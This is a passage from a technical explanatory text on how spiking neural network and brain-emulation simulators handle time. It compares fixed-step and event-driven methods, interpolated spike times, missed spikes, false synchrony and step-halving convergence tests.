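The receiving neuron has to use the offset too. In what Morrison and colleagues call the canonical version, each neuron goes through a step as follows:

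1. It sorts the spikes due in this step by their offsets.
2. It integrates exactly from the start of the step to the first spike, adds that spike's effect, integrates to the next one, and so on to the end of the step.
3. After each of these short stretches, it checks whether the potential has crossed the threshold. If so, it interpolates to find the time and sends out a spike of its own.

This works without a central schedule as long as every transmission delay lasts at least one timestep. A spike fired during a step can't reach any other neuron before the step is over, so when the program updates a neuron, all the inputs for that step are already in its buffer. The program can process them in their true order without checking what other neurons are doing during the same step.

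A faster version, which the paper calls prescient, needs no sorting. In a linear neuron the effects of separate inputs add up, so as soon as the program delivers a spike, it can calculate the spike's effect at the end of the step and add this to a running total. But this version checks the threshold only once per step, and it slightly misjudges the inputs in the step in which a refractory period ends.

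The error in spike times shrinks in proportion to h on the grid, and with interpolation it shrinks in proportion to h² for a straight line, h³ for a quadratic curve and h⁴ for a cubic one. A cubic curve can also match the slope of the potential at both ends of the step. Using one would reduce the example neuron's error from about four thousandths of a millisecond to less than a millionth. Morrison and colleagues found that higher-order curves added almost nothing to the running time of a network, so there is little reason to use a straight line except to explain the method.

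They also found that a program has to treat both incoming and outgoing spikes precisely. Using exact arrival times barely improved spike timing if the program still rounded the neuron's own spikes. Interpolating the outgoing spikes while rounding the incoming ones doesn't work well either, because the potential is then slightly wrong before the interpolation starts.

With the same timestep, these methods are slower than the grid because they do extra work for every spike, but they can reach a given accuracy with longer steps. In a test network of 12,800 neurons and 15.6 million synapses, the grid was faster if a typical spike-time error above 0.023 ms was acceptable, and the prescient version was faster for smaller errors. Spike-time errors were measured in a single neuron with similar input, because the network was chaotic and had no stable reference to compare with. Off-grid spikes also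 reduce the false synchrony that a shared grid creates between neurons.

Hanuschkin and colleagues developed the approach further in 2010, and their method is available in NEST, a widely used open-source simulator. NEST's *Simulations with precise spike times* explains that the older neuron models interpolate, so their precision depends on h, while the 2010 model locates the spike by an iterative search. The program can repeat this search until the answer is precise enough, even if h is long. Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues (2018) say in *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons* that this method was as accurate as event-driven simulation and required less computation. Programs of this kind are hybrids that move the whole network forward in fixed steps but let each neuron handle spikes at any time within a step.

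### Missed spikes

All these fixed-step programs must detect that a neuron has crossed its threshold before they can determine when it did. The standard test checks whether the potential is above the threshold at the end of each interval. If the potential rises above the threshold and drops back before the check, the program misses the crossing and the neuron doesn't fire.

Suppose the example neuron has no steady input and earlier spikes have brought it to 19 mV. At the start of a 1 ms step, it receives a brief current that fades with a time constant of 0.2 ms and would raise the potential by 2.5 mV in total if there were no leak. The potential peaks at 20.37 mV after 0.36 ms, then leaks down to 19.48 mV by the end of the step. The neuron should have fired, but the program misses the spike because it checks the potential only at 1 ms. With steps of 0.1 ms, it would have found 20.19 mV at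 0.2 ms and recorded a spike.

A missed spike is a different kind of error from a late one. *Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama* (2026) defines spike-time error only for spikes that occur in both the simulation and the true solution, and has to treat unequal numbers of spikes separately. A simulation that misses a spike also misses the reset, so the neuron continues from near the threshold instead of from the reset potential.

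Missed spikes are rare in practice. NEST's *Questions and answers about precise neurons* reports that the 2010 method misses up to 5 spikes per second in a network of about 10,000 neurons and 15 million synapses, with neurons firing at around 10 Hz. Such a network produces about 100,000 spikes per second, so it loses at most around 1 in 20,000. If the same fraction applied to a network of 86 billion neurons at the same firing rate, it would still lose up to about 43 million spikes every second. That may well be harmless, since 99.995% of the spikes would remain.

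Krishnan and colleagues measured how the miss rate depends on the strength of synapses. For biologically realistic strengths, the standard test missed fewer than one spike in a million checks, and for the weakest synapses fewer than one in a hundred million. These fractions look much smaller than NEST's mainly because they are per check, not per spike, and a hybrid program checks the threshold at every incoming spike. In one of their setups, the neuron received 250,000 input spikes a second and fired only seven times, so one miss in a hundred million checks would mean a lost spike about every 400 seconds. With unrealistically strong synapses and few inputs, up to one check in 500 missed a spike. Strong inputs push the potential further above the threshold, and infrequent inputs give it more time to fall back below the threshold before the next check.

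Krishnan and colleagues also devised a test that misses no spikes. Between inputs, the potential and the synaptic current completely describe their neuron, so each possible state is a point on a plane, and the threshold is a line across it. The standard test moves the neuron's point forward by one step and checks whether it has ended up beyond the line. The new test instead moves the line backwards in time. As it moves, the line sweeps over every state from which a neuron would touch the threshold during the step, including those from which it would drop back below before the step ends. If the neuron's state at the start of the step lies in that region, the neuron will fire.

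The program checks this with a short series of inequalities. One describes a curved boundary and is slow to compute, but a simpler check makes it unnecessary for most states. The test only establishes that a spike will happen, so the program still has to search for its time. For most of the settings tested, simulations took about 20 to 30% longer with the new test than with the standard one. The method suits neurons with linear equations. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons hardly need it, because once a spike starts, the potential rises sharply by itself and is hard to miss.

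### Event-driven simulation with a queue

An event-driven program keeps a queue, which is a list of future spikes sorted by time. Brette and colleagues describe the general procedure, which is easiest to follow without transmission delays:

1. For every neuron, the program calculates when it will fire if it receives no further input, and enters that time in the queue.
2. It takes the earliest spike from the queue. This one is certain, since nothing can happen before it that would change it.
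3. It moves the firing neuron forward to that moment, resets it and calculates its next spike.
4. It moves each receiving neuron forward to the same moment, adds the effect of the spike, and recalculates when that neuron will fire.

The program repeats the last three steps until the simulation ends. Most of the queued times are provisional, because a new input can make a spike happen earlier, delay it or cancel it.

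For the example neuron, the program enters 16.094 ms in the queue at the start. Suppose an inhibitory spike then arrives at 10 ms and lowers the potential by 2 mV. The program only then calculates the neuron's potential, which was 15.80 mV just before the spike and is 13.80 mV just after it. The neuron now needs another 8.06 ms to reach 20 mV, so the program replaces 16.094 ms with 18.062 ms. It calculated nothing for this neuron between 0 and 10 ms, while a fixed-step program would have updated it ten or a hundred times.

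With transmission delays, the arrival of each spike becomes a separate event in the queue. Delays complicate the program, but they also make the next arrivals certain. If every spike takes at least 1 ms to arrive, nothing that happens from now on can change which spikes arrive in the next millisecond.

*Is the cortical dynamics ergodic?* (2025) uses event-driven simulation for large networks of simple neurons, integrating exactly from one spike to the next. Researchers who train networks to use precise spike times also like this method, because the time of a spike normally changes smoothly with the strength of a synapse. On a grid, a slightly stronger synapse either leaves the spike where it was or moves it by a whole step. *Bullet Trains* (2026) compares the grid and event-driven methods for a single neuron over a range of synaptic strengths. With 1 ms steps, the spike time was off at nearly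 every strength, while the event-driven program stayed close to the true value.

### Why busy networks favor fixed steps

Event-driven simulation saves less work than neurons' low firing rates suggest, because a neuron that seldom fires may still receive input constantly. As Morrison and colleagues point out, a cortical neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 ms on average. An event-driven program has to update this neuron as often as a program with 0.1 ms steps does. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) assumes about three spikes a second, a typical rate for human cortex, and gets one input every 0.03 ms.

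Brette and colleagues put the costs into formulas. For N neurons with p synapses each, firing F times per second, a fixed-step program needs roughly this much work per second of model time:

c_U · N/h + c_P · F · N · p

Here c_U is the cost of updating one neuron and c_P that of delivering one spike to one synapse, which is usually little more than an addition. In an event-driven program the cost is roughly:

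(c_U + c_S + c_Q) · F · N · p

In the event-driven program, each delivered spike requires updating the receiving neuron, predicting its next spike again (c_S) and changing the queue (c_Q). For 100,000 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing once a second, N/h at a 0.1 ms step and F · N · p both come to a billion updates per simulated second. The event-driven program also has to make a billion predictions and keep the queue in order.

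Event-driven programs have the advantage when the network is quiet or the timing has to be very precise. A shorter timestep slows a fixed-step program but doesn't affect an event-driven one. In Mo and Tao's small network, Brian2 took 0.67 seconds with 1 ms steps and 30 seconds with 0.01 ms steps, while their event-driven program took 0.034 seconds. When they made the network larger without adding a learning rule, Brian2 with 1 ms steps was faster than their program. That comparison slightly favors Brian2, because 1 ms steps had given it about 15% too many spikes in the earlier test.

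Event-driven programs are also harder to run on large machines. According to *OACM* (2026), a standard event-driven program must process events in chronological order, so processors that hold connected neurons have to keep waiting for each other. Fixed-step programs are easier to write, but they also have to synchronize often, which adds more overhead as networks grow.

Many simulators combine the two approaches. A synapse carrying three spikes a second is idle for about 3,000 steps of 0.1 ms between spikes, while its neuron needs updating in almost every step. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* describes programs that therefore update neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives. *NEVESIM* describes an event-driven simulator that also runs fixed-step neurons, by treating each clock tick as an event.

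### Steps in voltage instead of time

Pure event-driven simulation works only for neurons simple enough that a program can calculate their state at any future time and when they will next spike. Zheng, Tonnelier and Martinez (2009) extended it to more complicated neurons in *Voltage-stepping schemes for the simulation of spiking neural networks*. They divide the range of the membrane potential into small, equal intervals. Within each interval, they replace the neuron's nonlinear equation with a linear approximation and calculate when the potential will leave the interval. Leaving the interval is an event for that neuron alone, and it affects other neurons only if it is a spike. The time steps are automatically long when the potential changes slowly and short when it changes quickly.

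Quantized-state methods are related but more general. Bergonzi, Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization-based simulation of spiking neurons*, tested them on leaky integrate-and-fire networks. In the simplest version, the program keeps a rounded copy of each variable and updates the copy only when the variable differs from it by a fixed amount, the quantum. It calculates rates of change from the copies, so every variable changes at a constant rate between updates, which makes threshold crossings easy to find.

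With a quantum of 1 mV, the example neuron first rises at 2.5 mV per millisecond and reaches 1 mV after 0.4 ms. The program then recalculates the slope as 2.4 mV per millisecond, and the next millivolt takes 0.42 ms. The last millivolt before the threshold takes 1.67 ms. After 20 steps the neuron fires at 15.33 ms, 0.77 ms early, which is about as inaccurate as forward Euler with 1 ms steps. A quantum of 0.1 mV takes 200 steps and reduces the error to 0.08 ms. Second- and third-order versions let the copies follow sloping or curved lines and need far fewer steps for the same accuracy.

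For linear systems that settle on their own, such as a leaky neuron between spikes, the error stays below a limit proportional to the quantum. Bergonzi and colleagues note that voltage-stepping has no such guarantee, becomes very complex for neurons with more than one variable, and has published tests only on networks of up to 100 neurons. Both approaches replace the time grid with a grid on the neuron's state.

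### How exact are exact spike times?

Morrison and colleagues argue that a simulation's accuracy depends mainly on the neuron model. They reject the common views that event-driven simulation is exact and that fixed-step simulation is approximate. Some simple neurons, such as the example neuron with its steady input, have a formula for the time of the next spike. There is usually no such formula when a neuron also receives a synaptic current that rises and decays, so the event-driven program has to search for the spike time, much as the 2010 hybrid method does.

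Mo and Tao's program, for instance, first calculates the highest potential the neuron will reach. If this is above the threshold, the program narrows down the time of the crossing by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The simulator in *Training event-based neural networks with exact gradients via Differentiable ODE Solving* (2026) handles neurons whose equations have no exact solution. It integrates the equations numerically and searches for a crossing when the potential is below the threshold at one solver step and above it at the next. Its spike times can't be more accurate than the solver, and, like a fixed-step program, it could miss a neuron that crosses the threshold and returns within one step.

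Even a perfect formula runs on a computer that stores numbers with limited precision. According to NEST's answers, two machines that use different number formats, or calculate exponentials slightly differently, will soon produce different spike trains from the same event-driven network, because network activity is chaotic and amplifies tiny differences.

The recorded time also has limited precision. Computers usually store a number with about 16 significant digits, so the larger the number, the coarser its last digit. If an emulation recorded model time as a single count of milliseconds, it could distinguish moments about 0.000004 ms apart after one year, but after 80 years they would have to be about 0.0005 ms apart. Morrison and colleagues avoid this by storing a whole number of timesteps and a separate offset, which keeps the offset equally precise however long the simulation runs.

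Whether it uses fixed steps or events, a digital computer can represent only a finite number of moments within each millisecond. An event-driven emulation has no timestep, but its spikes still fall on a very fine grid. If experience required continuous time, switching from fixed steps to events would not provide it.

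## Updating every neuron at once

A fixed-step program must give each spike a time and also determine which state of the network each neuron responds to. Most programs update neurons synchronously. They compute every neuron's state at t + h from the state of the whole network at time t, and only then replace the old state with the new one. A change in one neuron during a step therefore can't affect another neuron until the step is over, and on a grid all spikes from the same step get the same time.

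Brains have no common tick like this. Rhythms coordinate the firing of many neurons, but the neurons produce these rhythms themselves, and each cell fires at its own moment. The alternative to updating every neuron at once is an asynchronous update, which changes one unit at a time so that the next unit can respond to the result. In some systems, the choice between these two methods determines the outcome.

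### Two units that copy each other

In the smallest example, two units each have a value of +1 or −1, and each copies the other's value. They start at (+1, −1).

With synchronous updating, each unit copies the other's old value at the same time, so the pair switches between (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) forever. With one update at a time, the first unit to update copies the other, and the pair stops changing. It settles at (−1, −1) if the left unit goes first and at (+1, +1) if the right unit does.

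A neuron's potential doesn't jump to a new value like this between spikes. For a more realistic version, suppose that the values x and y can be any number and drift towards each other with time constant τ:

dx/dt = (y − x)/τ

dy/dt = (x − y)/τ

In continuous time, the gap between the two units shrinks smoothly and both end up at 0. A synchronous forward Euler step of length h multiplies the gap by 1 − 2h/τ. With h = τ this factor is −1, which reproduces the endless alternation of the copying units exactly. With h = τ/10 it is 0.8, close to the correct 0.82, and the alternation disappears.

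Updating x before y with h = τ/10 also makes the units converge, but to −0.05 instead of 0, because x moves towards y's old value while y moves towards x's new one. With h = τ/100 they converge to −0.005. For quantities that change gradually, the order of updates matters less as the step gets shorter. It matters most for units that change a lot in a single step, such as a neuron at its threshold.

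### Cooperation with and without a common clock

The best-known dispute about synchronous updating comes from the study of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put players on a square grid, where each one played against its neighbors. All players then updated at the same time, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns, and others took this as evidence that living in a fixed territory favors cooperation.

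Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), repeated the experiment on a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the middle. With synchronous updating, they got Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, which was still there after 217 generations. They then divided each generation into microsteps so short that at most one player changed in each, while the average player still updated once per generation. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. In their runs, this happened from any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

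They concluded that a simulation of a system without a global clock should update its parts one at a time, unless someone can show that a real clock coordinates them. But in their own further runs, cooperation survived when players updated one at a time but responded to outdated scores, and longer delays led to more cooperation. So the lack of a common clock was not enough by itself to destroy cooperation. The result also depended on how quickly information about a player's change reached its neighbours, and in brains such information takes time to travel.

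Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied the same game with updates between fully synchronous and fully asynchronous, and found evidence that it switches abruptly from one kind of outcome to another.

Updating one unit at a time can also distort a simulation. In *On the temporal resolution limits of numerical simulations in complex systems*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2024) compared several ways of simulating an infection that people can catch again after recovering. In continuous time, the infection in a small group always dies out eventually. When everyone was updated at once, it lasted longer as the timestep grew, and at the longest timestep tested, a fully infected group stayed that way permanently. Updating one randomly chosen person at a time allowed only changes that can really happen, but it lost their timing because every update counted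 as the same amount of time. A third method, which draws the time of each event from the model's rates, allowed only those changes and preserved their timing.

Neurons respond to when their inputs arrive, so losing that timing would be a serious defect in a brain emulation. A builder who wants to avoid updating every neuron on a common tick therefore can't just update them in random order. The workable options are a synchronous update with a short enough timestep or an event-driven program that calculates when each event happens.

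### False coincidences and false synchrony

When spikes can only fall on grid points, neurons can respond to coincidences that never happened. Linssen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that receives spikes at slightly different times within a 1 ms step. The program adds them at the same moment, and the neuron fires. In an event-driven simulation, the effect of the earlier spikes has faded a little by the time the later ones arrive, so the neuron stays silent.

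A difference of 0.2 mV can determine whether the example neuron fires. Suppose a steady input holds it at 15 mV, and two spikes that each add 2.55 mV arrive 0.1 and 0.9 ms into a step. On a 1 ms grid, the potential reaches 20.1 mV and the neuron fires. In continuous time, the effect of the first spike has shrunk to 2.35 mV by the time the second arrives, so the potential peaks at 19.9 mV, just below the threshold.

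The grid can also synchronize neurons that would otherwise fire at different times. If two unconnected copies of the example neuron receive the steady input that makes each fire every 16.09 ms, and one starts half a millisecond behind the other, it stays half a millisecond behind in continuous time. On a 1 ms grid, one crosses the threshold at 16.09 ms and the other at 16.59 ms, so the program records both spikes at 17 ms and resets both neurons together. They are then in the same state and receive the same input, so they stay synchronized. If the second neuron instead starts half a millisecond ahead, it crosses at 15.59 ms and the program records its spike at 16 ms. The gap then doubles to 1 ms and stays there.

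Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, studied this effect in a whole network. They simulated 128 identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each connected to all the others by excitatory synapses. Each neuron received a steady, noise-free current strong enough to make it fire regularly on its own. They varied the synaptic strength and measured how synchronous the network became.

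Their measure averages the potential of all neurons at each moment and calculates the variance of this average over time. It then divides this by the variance of a single neuron's potential over time, averaged across neurons. If all neurons' potentials rise and fall together, the average varies as much as each neuron does, and the result is 1. If the neurons are all at different points in their cycles, the ups and downs cancel, and the result is close to 0.

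The network needed remarkably short steps to get this number right:

| Method | Longest step for a 10% error in synchrony | Longest step for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 0.031 ms | 0.0020 ms |
| Second-order Runge-Kutta | 0.062 ms | 0.0039 ms |
| Second-order Runge-Kutta, interpolated spike times | 0.25 ms | 0.063 ms |

Even the usual 0.1 ms step is too long for either uncorrected method to reach 10% accuracy. The starting conditions suggest why. NEST Simulator's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations* provides a version of the network that anyone can run. Without connections, its neurons would fire about every 20.4 ms, and they start evenly spread over half of this cycle, so neighbours in the firing order are only 0.08 ms apart. A 1 ms grid would make about a dozen of them fire at the same moment, and even a 0.1 ms grid would make some pairs fire together.

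The solution was to interpolate the time of each spike between grid points and recompute the potential after the reset from that time. As the table shows, this allowed steps 16 times longer for an error of 1%. Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, explain why a better integration method isn't enough by itself. A program that resets a neuron at the end of a step ignores how much the potential has risen since the neuron fired. This error is proportional to h, however precise the rest of the calculation is. In their tests on a ring of 128 neurons, without the correction, even fourth-order Runge-Kutta was no more accurate than a corrected forward Euler method. With the correction and a cubic curve for the spike times, Runge-Kutta reached six-digit accuracy with steps of 0.5 ms, whereas a first-order method would have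 needed steps of a millionth of a millisecond.

Not every simulator offers this fix. Brian, a popular one, does not calculate spike times within a step or pass them on, according to an answer in *LIF spiking times*, a thread on its user forum. This is true even when Brian solves the equations exactly between grid points.

Morrison and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own neuron model. On the grid, the synchrony was considerably wrong even with steps of about 0.03 ms, while their interpolating method got it right with steps of 0.25 ms. To reduce the error in synchrony to around 1%, they needed single neurons' spike times to be accurate to within 0.01 ms. The grid distorted the network's synchrony more even when the methods were equally accurate for a single neuron, so testing neurons one at a time would miss the problem. This extra distortion probably occurs because the grid moves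 all neurons' spikes to the same set of moments, so the errors don't average out.

The network is an unusually sensitive test, though, because its neurons are identical, free of noise and all connected to each other. Real neurons differ and receive irregular input, which tends to keep them from firing in synchrony. Hansel and colleagues suggested that noise might smooth out the effects of the grid. Morrison and colleagues found that the error vanished as the network approached the asynchronous state, in which neurons fire independently of each other. An emulated cortex in a mostly asynchronous state should therefore be affected much less than the table suggests.

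Some neuroscientists have proposed that the brain uses synchronous firing to mark which features belong to the same object, such as the color and outline of a cup. If this disputed idea is right, timesteps that make unrelated neurons fire together could change which features an emulated person perceives as belonging to the same object.

### Ties between spikes at a synapse

Shared spike times cause a different problem at synapses that follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the learning rule described earlier. Under this rule, the order of two spikes decides whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. The change is largest when the spikes are close together and fades over some 20 ms, so a tiny shift in timing that reverses their order can turn the greatest strengthening into the greatest weakening, or the reverse.

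Suppose the maximum change is 1% in either direction. If the input arrives 10 ms before the neuron fires, the synapse strengthens by 0.61%, and moving the input by a millisecond changes this by only about 0.03 percentage points. If it arrives 0.3 ms after the neuron fires, the synapse should weaken by 0.99%. But on a 1 ms grid, the two events may well fall on the same grid point, and their order is then lost. If the program counts ties as "input first", the synapse strengthens by 1% instead.

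How often this happens depends on the length of the step, h. If two neurons fire independently at r spikes per second, ties occur about r² · h times per second. At 10 spikes per second, each synapse has about one tie every 10 seconds with a 1 ms step, and one every 100 seconds with a 0.1 ms step. Connected neurons will produce more ties than this, since one helps to make the other fire.

No fixed rule for ties gets every case right. In simple models where an arriving spike raises the potential at once, the input that pushes a neuron over the threshold has the same grid time as the spike it causes. A program that ignores ties would then fail to strengthen a synapse when its input made the neuron fire. Counting every tie as "input first" gets these cases right, but it also strengthens synapses whose input arrived just too late. Linssen and colleagues' modelling language lets the builder set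 priorities for simultaneous events. This makes the choice explicit and repeatable, but it can't recover the true order of events that were assigned the same grid time.

Rudolph and Destexhe (2007), in *How much can we trust neural simulation strategies?*, compared fixed-step and event-driven programs on single neurons and small networks of integrate-and-fire neurons. The choice of program could severely alter the simulated activity, and the differences were drastic in models with spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Because the networks were small, it is hard to say how much would change in a whole brain, where each neuron has thousands of synapses and single errors may average out. But a consistent bias from the tie rule wouldn't average out, and over years of model time it could affect what an emulated person learns and remembers.

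### Why transmission delays rescue most cases

Rounding spike times causes false coincidences and ties. Updating every neuron at once raises a separate worry, that neurons may respond to outdated information about each other. For spiking neurons, the interpolating methods already prevent this by requiring every transmission delay to last at least one timestep, so no spike can affect another neuron during the step in which it was fired.

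Suppose the program is computing the step from 5 to 6 ms, and the shortest delay in the network is 1 ms. A neuron that fires after 5 ms can't affect any other neuron until after 6 ms. Every spike that arrives during the step must therefore have started at or before 5 ms, so the program already has it in its buffers. It can update the neurons in any order, or all at once, and get the same result without losing causal order.

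Morrison and colleagues show that if spikes take no time to travel, the order in which a program updates neurons can make the same spike arrive at different neurons at different times. Suppose the program updates neuron B, then neuron A, then neuron C, and A fires at the end of the step. C can still respond to A's spike in the same step, but the program has already updated B, so B responds one step later.

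If each of the two copying units copies the value that the other had 1 ms ago, a pair that starts at (+1, −1) alternates every millisecond, even in continuous time. A synchronous program with 1 ms steps reproduces this behavior exactly, and the version that settles immediately would be wrong. Whether the alternation is an artifact therefore depends on how long signals take in the system being simulated. Huberman and Glance's delayed players support the same conclusion.

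Most emulations meet the condition easily. In the fruit fly model, for example, the delay is 18 steps. If a model has no transmission delays, a synchronous program in effect adds a delay of one step, because a spike can only affect other neurons in the next step. Changing the timestep then changes how fast signals travel through the network, so a builder who shortens it to improve accuracy also simulates a slightly different brain.

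The guarantee doesn't apply to electrical connections, where current flows directly between two cells and each potential continuously affects the other. The program can treat the neighbour's potential as fixed during a step, which is accurate only if the step is short, or it can repeat the step until the two results agree.

The guarantee that causes come before their effects does not remove rounding errors. Two spikes from unrelated neurons can still reach a third neuron in the same step, and the program loses their order unless it stores spike times more precisely than the timestep.

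### Simultaneous in model time, one after another in hardware time

In a synchronous update, all the neurons change at the same moment in the simulation, but the computer may calculate those changes at different times. A single processor running the fruit fly model would have to compute its neurons one after another. It might finish the last neuron long after the first, but it assigns the same model time to both.

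The program must not overwrite values it still needs, or the order in which the hardware performs the updates can affect the model. In the example of the copying units, if a program replaces the left value with the right one and then replaces the right value with the new left one, the result is (−1, −1), as in an asynchronous update, even though the update was meant to be synchronous. A correct program stores both old values until it has computed both new ones. In a spiking network with delays, the buffers for incoming spikes serve this purpose.

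Conversely, two processors can work on different model times at the same moment. Since a spike in the fly takes 1.8 ms to arrive, two processors could each compute 18 steps of 0.1 ms before exchanging spikes. One might have reached 6.5 ms of model time while the other is still at 5.2 ms. Morrison and colleagues note that exchanging spikes once per minimum delay is enough. They add that each neuron could have its own timestep, as long as the program keeps to these exchange times.

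An asynchronous, event-driven simulator has no common timestep. It updates a neuron only when an event affects it, so at any moment in hardware time, the stored states of different neurons belong to different model times.

Neuromorphic chips differ in how they time neuron updates. On Intel's Loihi chips, the cores exchange spikes without a shared clock signal, but they wait for each other before starting the next timestep. On SpiNNaker machines, each core follows its own timer and handles spikes as they arrive, so neurons on different cores don't update at exactly the same instant. Some analog chips have no timestep at all, because the voltage in a physical circuit represents the membrane potential and changes continuously. Linssen and colleagues can generate code for both SpiNNaker and the NEST simulator from one description of a neuron, but they warn that the same model can behave differently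 depending on the platform and the timestep.

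## Checking whether the step size changed what the network does

After choosing a method, a timestep and a rule for spike times, a builder still has to check whether those choices were good enough. For a single neuron, the builder can run the emulation again with a much shorter step and see whether the neuron fires at the same times. A network nearly always fails this test, even when nothing is wrong, because networks of spiking neurons are usually chaotic. A tiny difference between two runs grows until they have no sequence of spikes in common.

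### What one extra spike does

In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) simulated a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, arranged along the nerve tracts in a scan of a human brain. They switched off all random input so that two runs from the same starting state would be identical. Then they made one neuron in the frontal cortex fire a single extra spike. This caused some neurons to fire extra spikes and others to miss spikes, and within half a second it had changed the activity of every neuron in the model.

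On average, the model's total electrical activity took 400 ms to move one standard deviation away from the undisturbed run. Removing a spike had the same effect as adding one, and the type and location of the neuron made no significant difference. A single extra synaptic input, which is a weaker disturbance, took longer to spread and often had no effect.

A disturbance reaches every part of the network well before it becomes large. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) forced one spike in the visual cortex of a model with 3.5 million neurons in 34 cortical areas. They noted when each area first produced one spike more or fewer than in an undisturbed run. In the version that best matched human recordings, this took 25 ms on average, and no area took longer than 50 ms.

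Nobody can restart a living brain from the same state, so the evidence that real cortex behaves like this is indirect. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports that one extra spike leads to about 28 further spikes among the neurons that receive it, based on recordings from the cortex of living rats. A cortical neuron has thousands of targets, so each target is only slightly more likely to fire, but a disturbance that produces 28 others has a good chance of growing.

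Timestep errors are much smaller than an extra spike, but they are large enough to make a run diverge in the same way. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons. They kept all the random numbers the same and gave the neurons a current pulse so weak that it shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 ms. The disturbed run eventually ended up about as far from the original as runs with an extra spike. On a 0.1 ms grid, rounding delays spikes by 0.05 ms on average, and this error repeats with every spike.

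A shorter step postpones the divergence but doesn't prevent it. Suppose that a difference between two runs doubles every 10 ms. An initial difference of δ₀ then grows to:

δ(t) = δ₀ · 2^(t/10)

If an error doubles every 10 ms, halving the initial error delays the divergence by 10 ms, and reducing it to a hundredth delays it by about 66 ms. Even an error of 10⁻¹⁵ mV, about the smallest that Morrison and colleagues achieved, would reach 1 mV after 50 doublings, or half a second. Real networks don't have one constant doubling time, but the calculation shows why extra precision helps so little.

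NEST's developers therefore say that comparing exact spike sequences from different solvers in a recurrent network is not meaningful. Two emulations of the same person, one run with 0.1 ms steps and the other with 0.05 ms steps, will soon produce different spikes, but this alone is no reason to think either is defective.

Exact comparison still works for single neurons, which is why Morrison and colleagues measured spike-time errors there. It can also reveal programming mistakes. Lu and colleagues ran a small test network both inside the Digital Brain and on ordinary processors, and for one second the spike times agreed to the millisecond. Because both versions used the same calculations, this confirms that the supercomputer ran the program correctly but does not show whether the step was short enough.

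### Halving the step

The better test is to run the network with steps of h, h/2 and h/4 and compare quantities that chaos doesn't disrupt, such as average firing rates. If the results still change noticeably from one step size to the next, the builder halves the step again.

The single example neuron shows how three runs can reveal the size of an error when nobody knows the right answer. These are the times at which forward Euler makes it cross the threshold, before any rounding to the grid:

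| Timestep | Threshold crossing | Change from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 15.276 ms | |
| 0.5 ms | 15.689 ms | +0.413 ms |
| 0.25 ms | 15.892 ms | +0.204 ms |

Each change is about half as large as the one before, as expected for a first-order method. If the pattern continues, the next changes will be about 0.102 ms, 0.051 ms and so on, which add up to 0.204 ms. The estimate for an infinitely short step is therefore 16.096 ms, close to the exact answer of 16.094 ms. With a second-order method, each change would be about a quarter of the one before, and the remaining error would be about a third of the last change.

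Two runs with different step sizes can agree by accident, so a third is needed. If a neuron crosses its threshold at 15.6 ms, a program that rounds up to the grid records 16 ms with both a 1 ms step and a 0.5 ms step. A third run with a 0.25 ms step records 15.75 ms, which reveals the error.

In a network, the builder also has to allow for variation between runs. Two runs with the same timestep will differ if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a simulation. So the builder should run each step size with several seeds, and attribute a difference to the step size only if it is larger than the differences between seeds.

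Averaging over many neurons makes small errors easier to see. A neuron that fires four times a second produces about 40 spikes in ten seconds, and if it fires at random, that count typically varies by 16%. The total for 80,000 such neurons would vary by only 0.06% if they fired independently. Real neurons are partly correlated, so their total varies more, but it can still reveal an error far too small to notice in any one cell.

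Some networks can settle into more than one pattern of activity, which may make an average misleading. At certain connection strengths, Pronold and colleagues' model stayed in either a high-activity or a low-activity state, depending on the random seed. For a network like this, it is better to compare how often each state occurs at each step size.

Firing rates are the easiest to compare but a weak test, because the false synchrony described in the previous section could alter which neurons fire together while barely changing the average rate. The builder should also compare how irregularly neurons fire, how strongly pairs of neurons are correlated and how synchronous whole populations are.

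None of these measures shows whether the network still functions the same way. To test that, the builder can present the same stimulus many times at each step size, or silence the same group of neurons, and compare the average responses. If the synapses change with learning, the builder should train the network separately at each step size, then compare the resulting synaptic strengths and test what the network remembers. The builder can also compare behavior. For an emulated fly, this might mean how often it reaches an odor source. For an emulated person, it would include memory, reaction times and choices, measured as frequencies over many trials because chaos alone could change a single choice.

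Researchers have not agreed on a set of tests for whether the step size changed what the network does. Zanichelli and colleagues call the lack of standard evaluation criteria one of the main problems facing brain emulation. They want tests to cover behavior in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as the prediction of neural activity.

A step-halving test is fair only if nothing else changes with the step. Transmission delays have to keep their length in milliseconds, and random input has to keep its strength per unit of time. If a builder fitted the synapses to a real brain while running the model with 1 ms steps, the fitted values may partly compensate for the errors of that step. The emulation could then match the brain less well with a shorter step until the builder refits it.

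The builder can stop reducing the step size once further reductions change the network's behavior too little to matter for the emulation's purpose. NEST's developers recommend the fastest method that is precise enough, with occasional control runs at higher precision. For an emulated person, the required precision depends on how large a change in memory or temperament would be acceptable, which a convergence test cannot determine.

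### A cortical circuit on two machines

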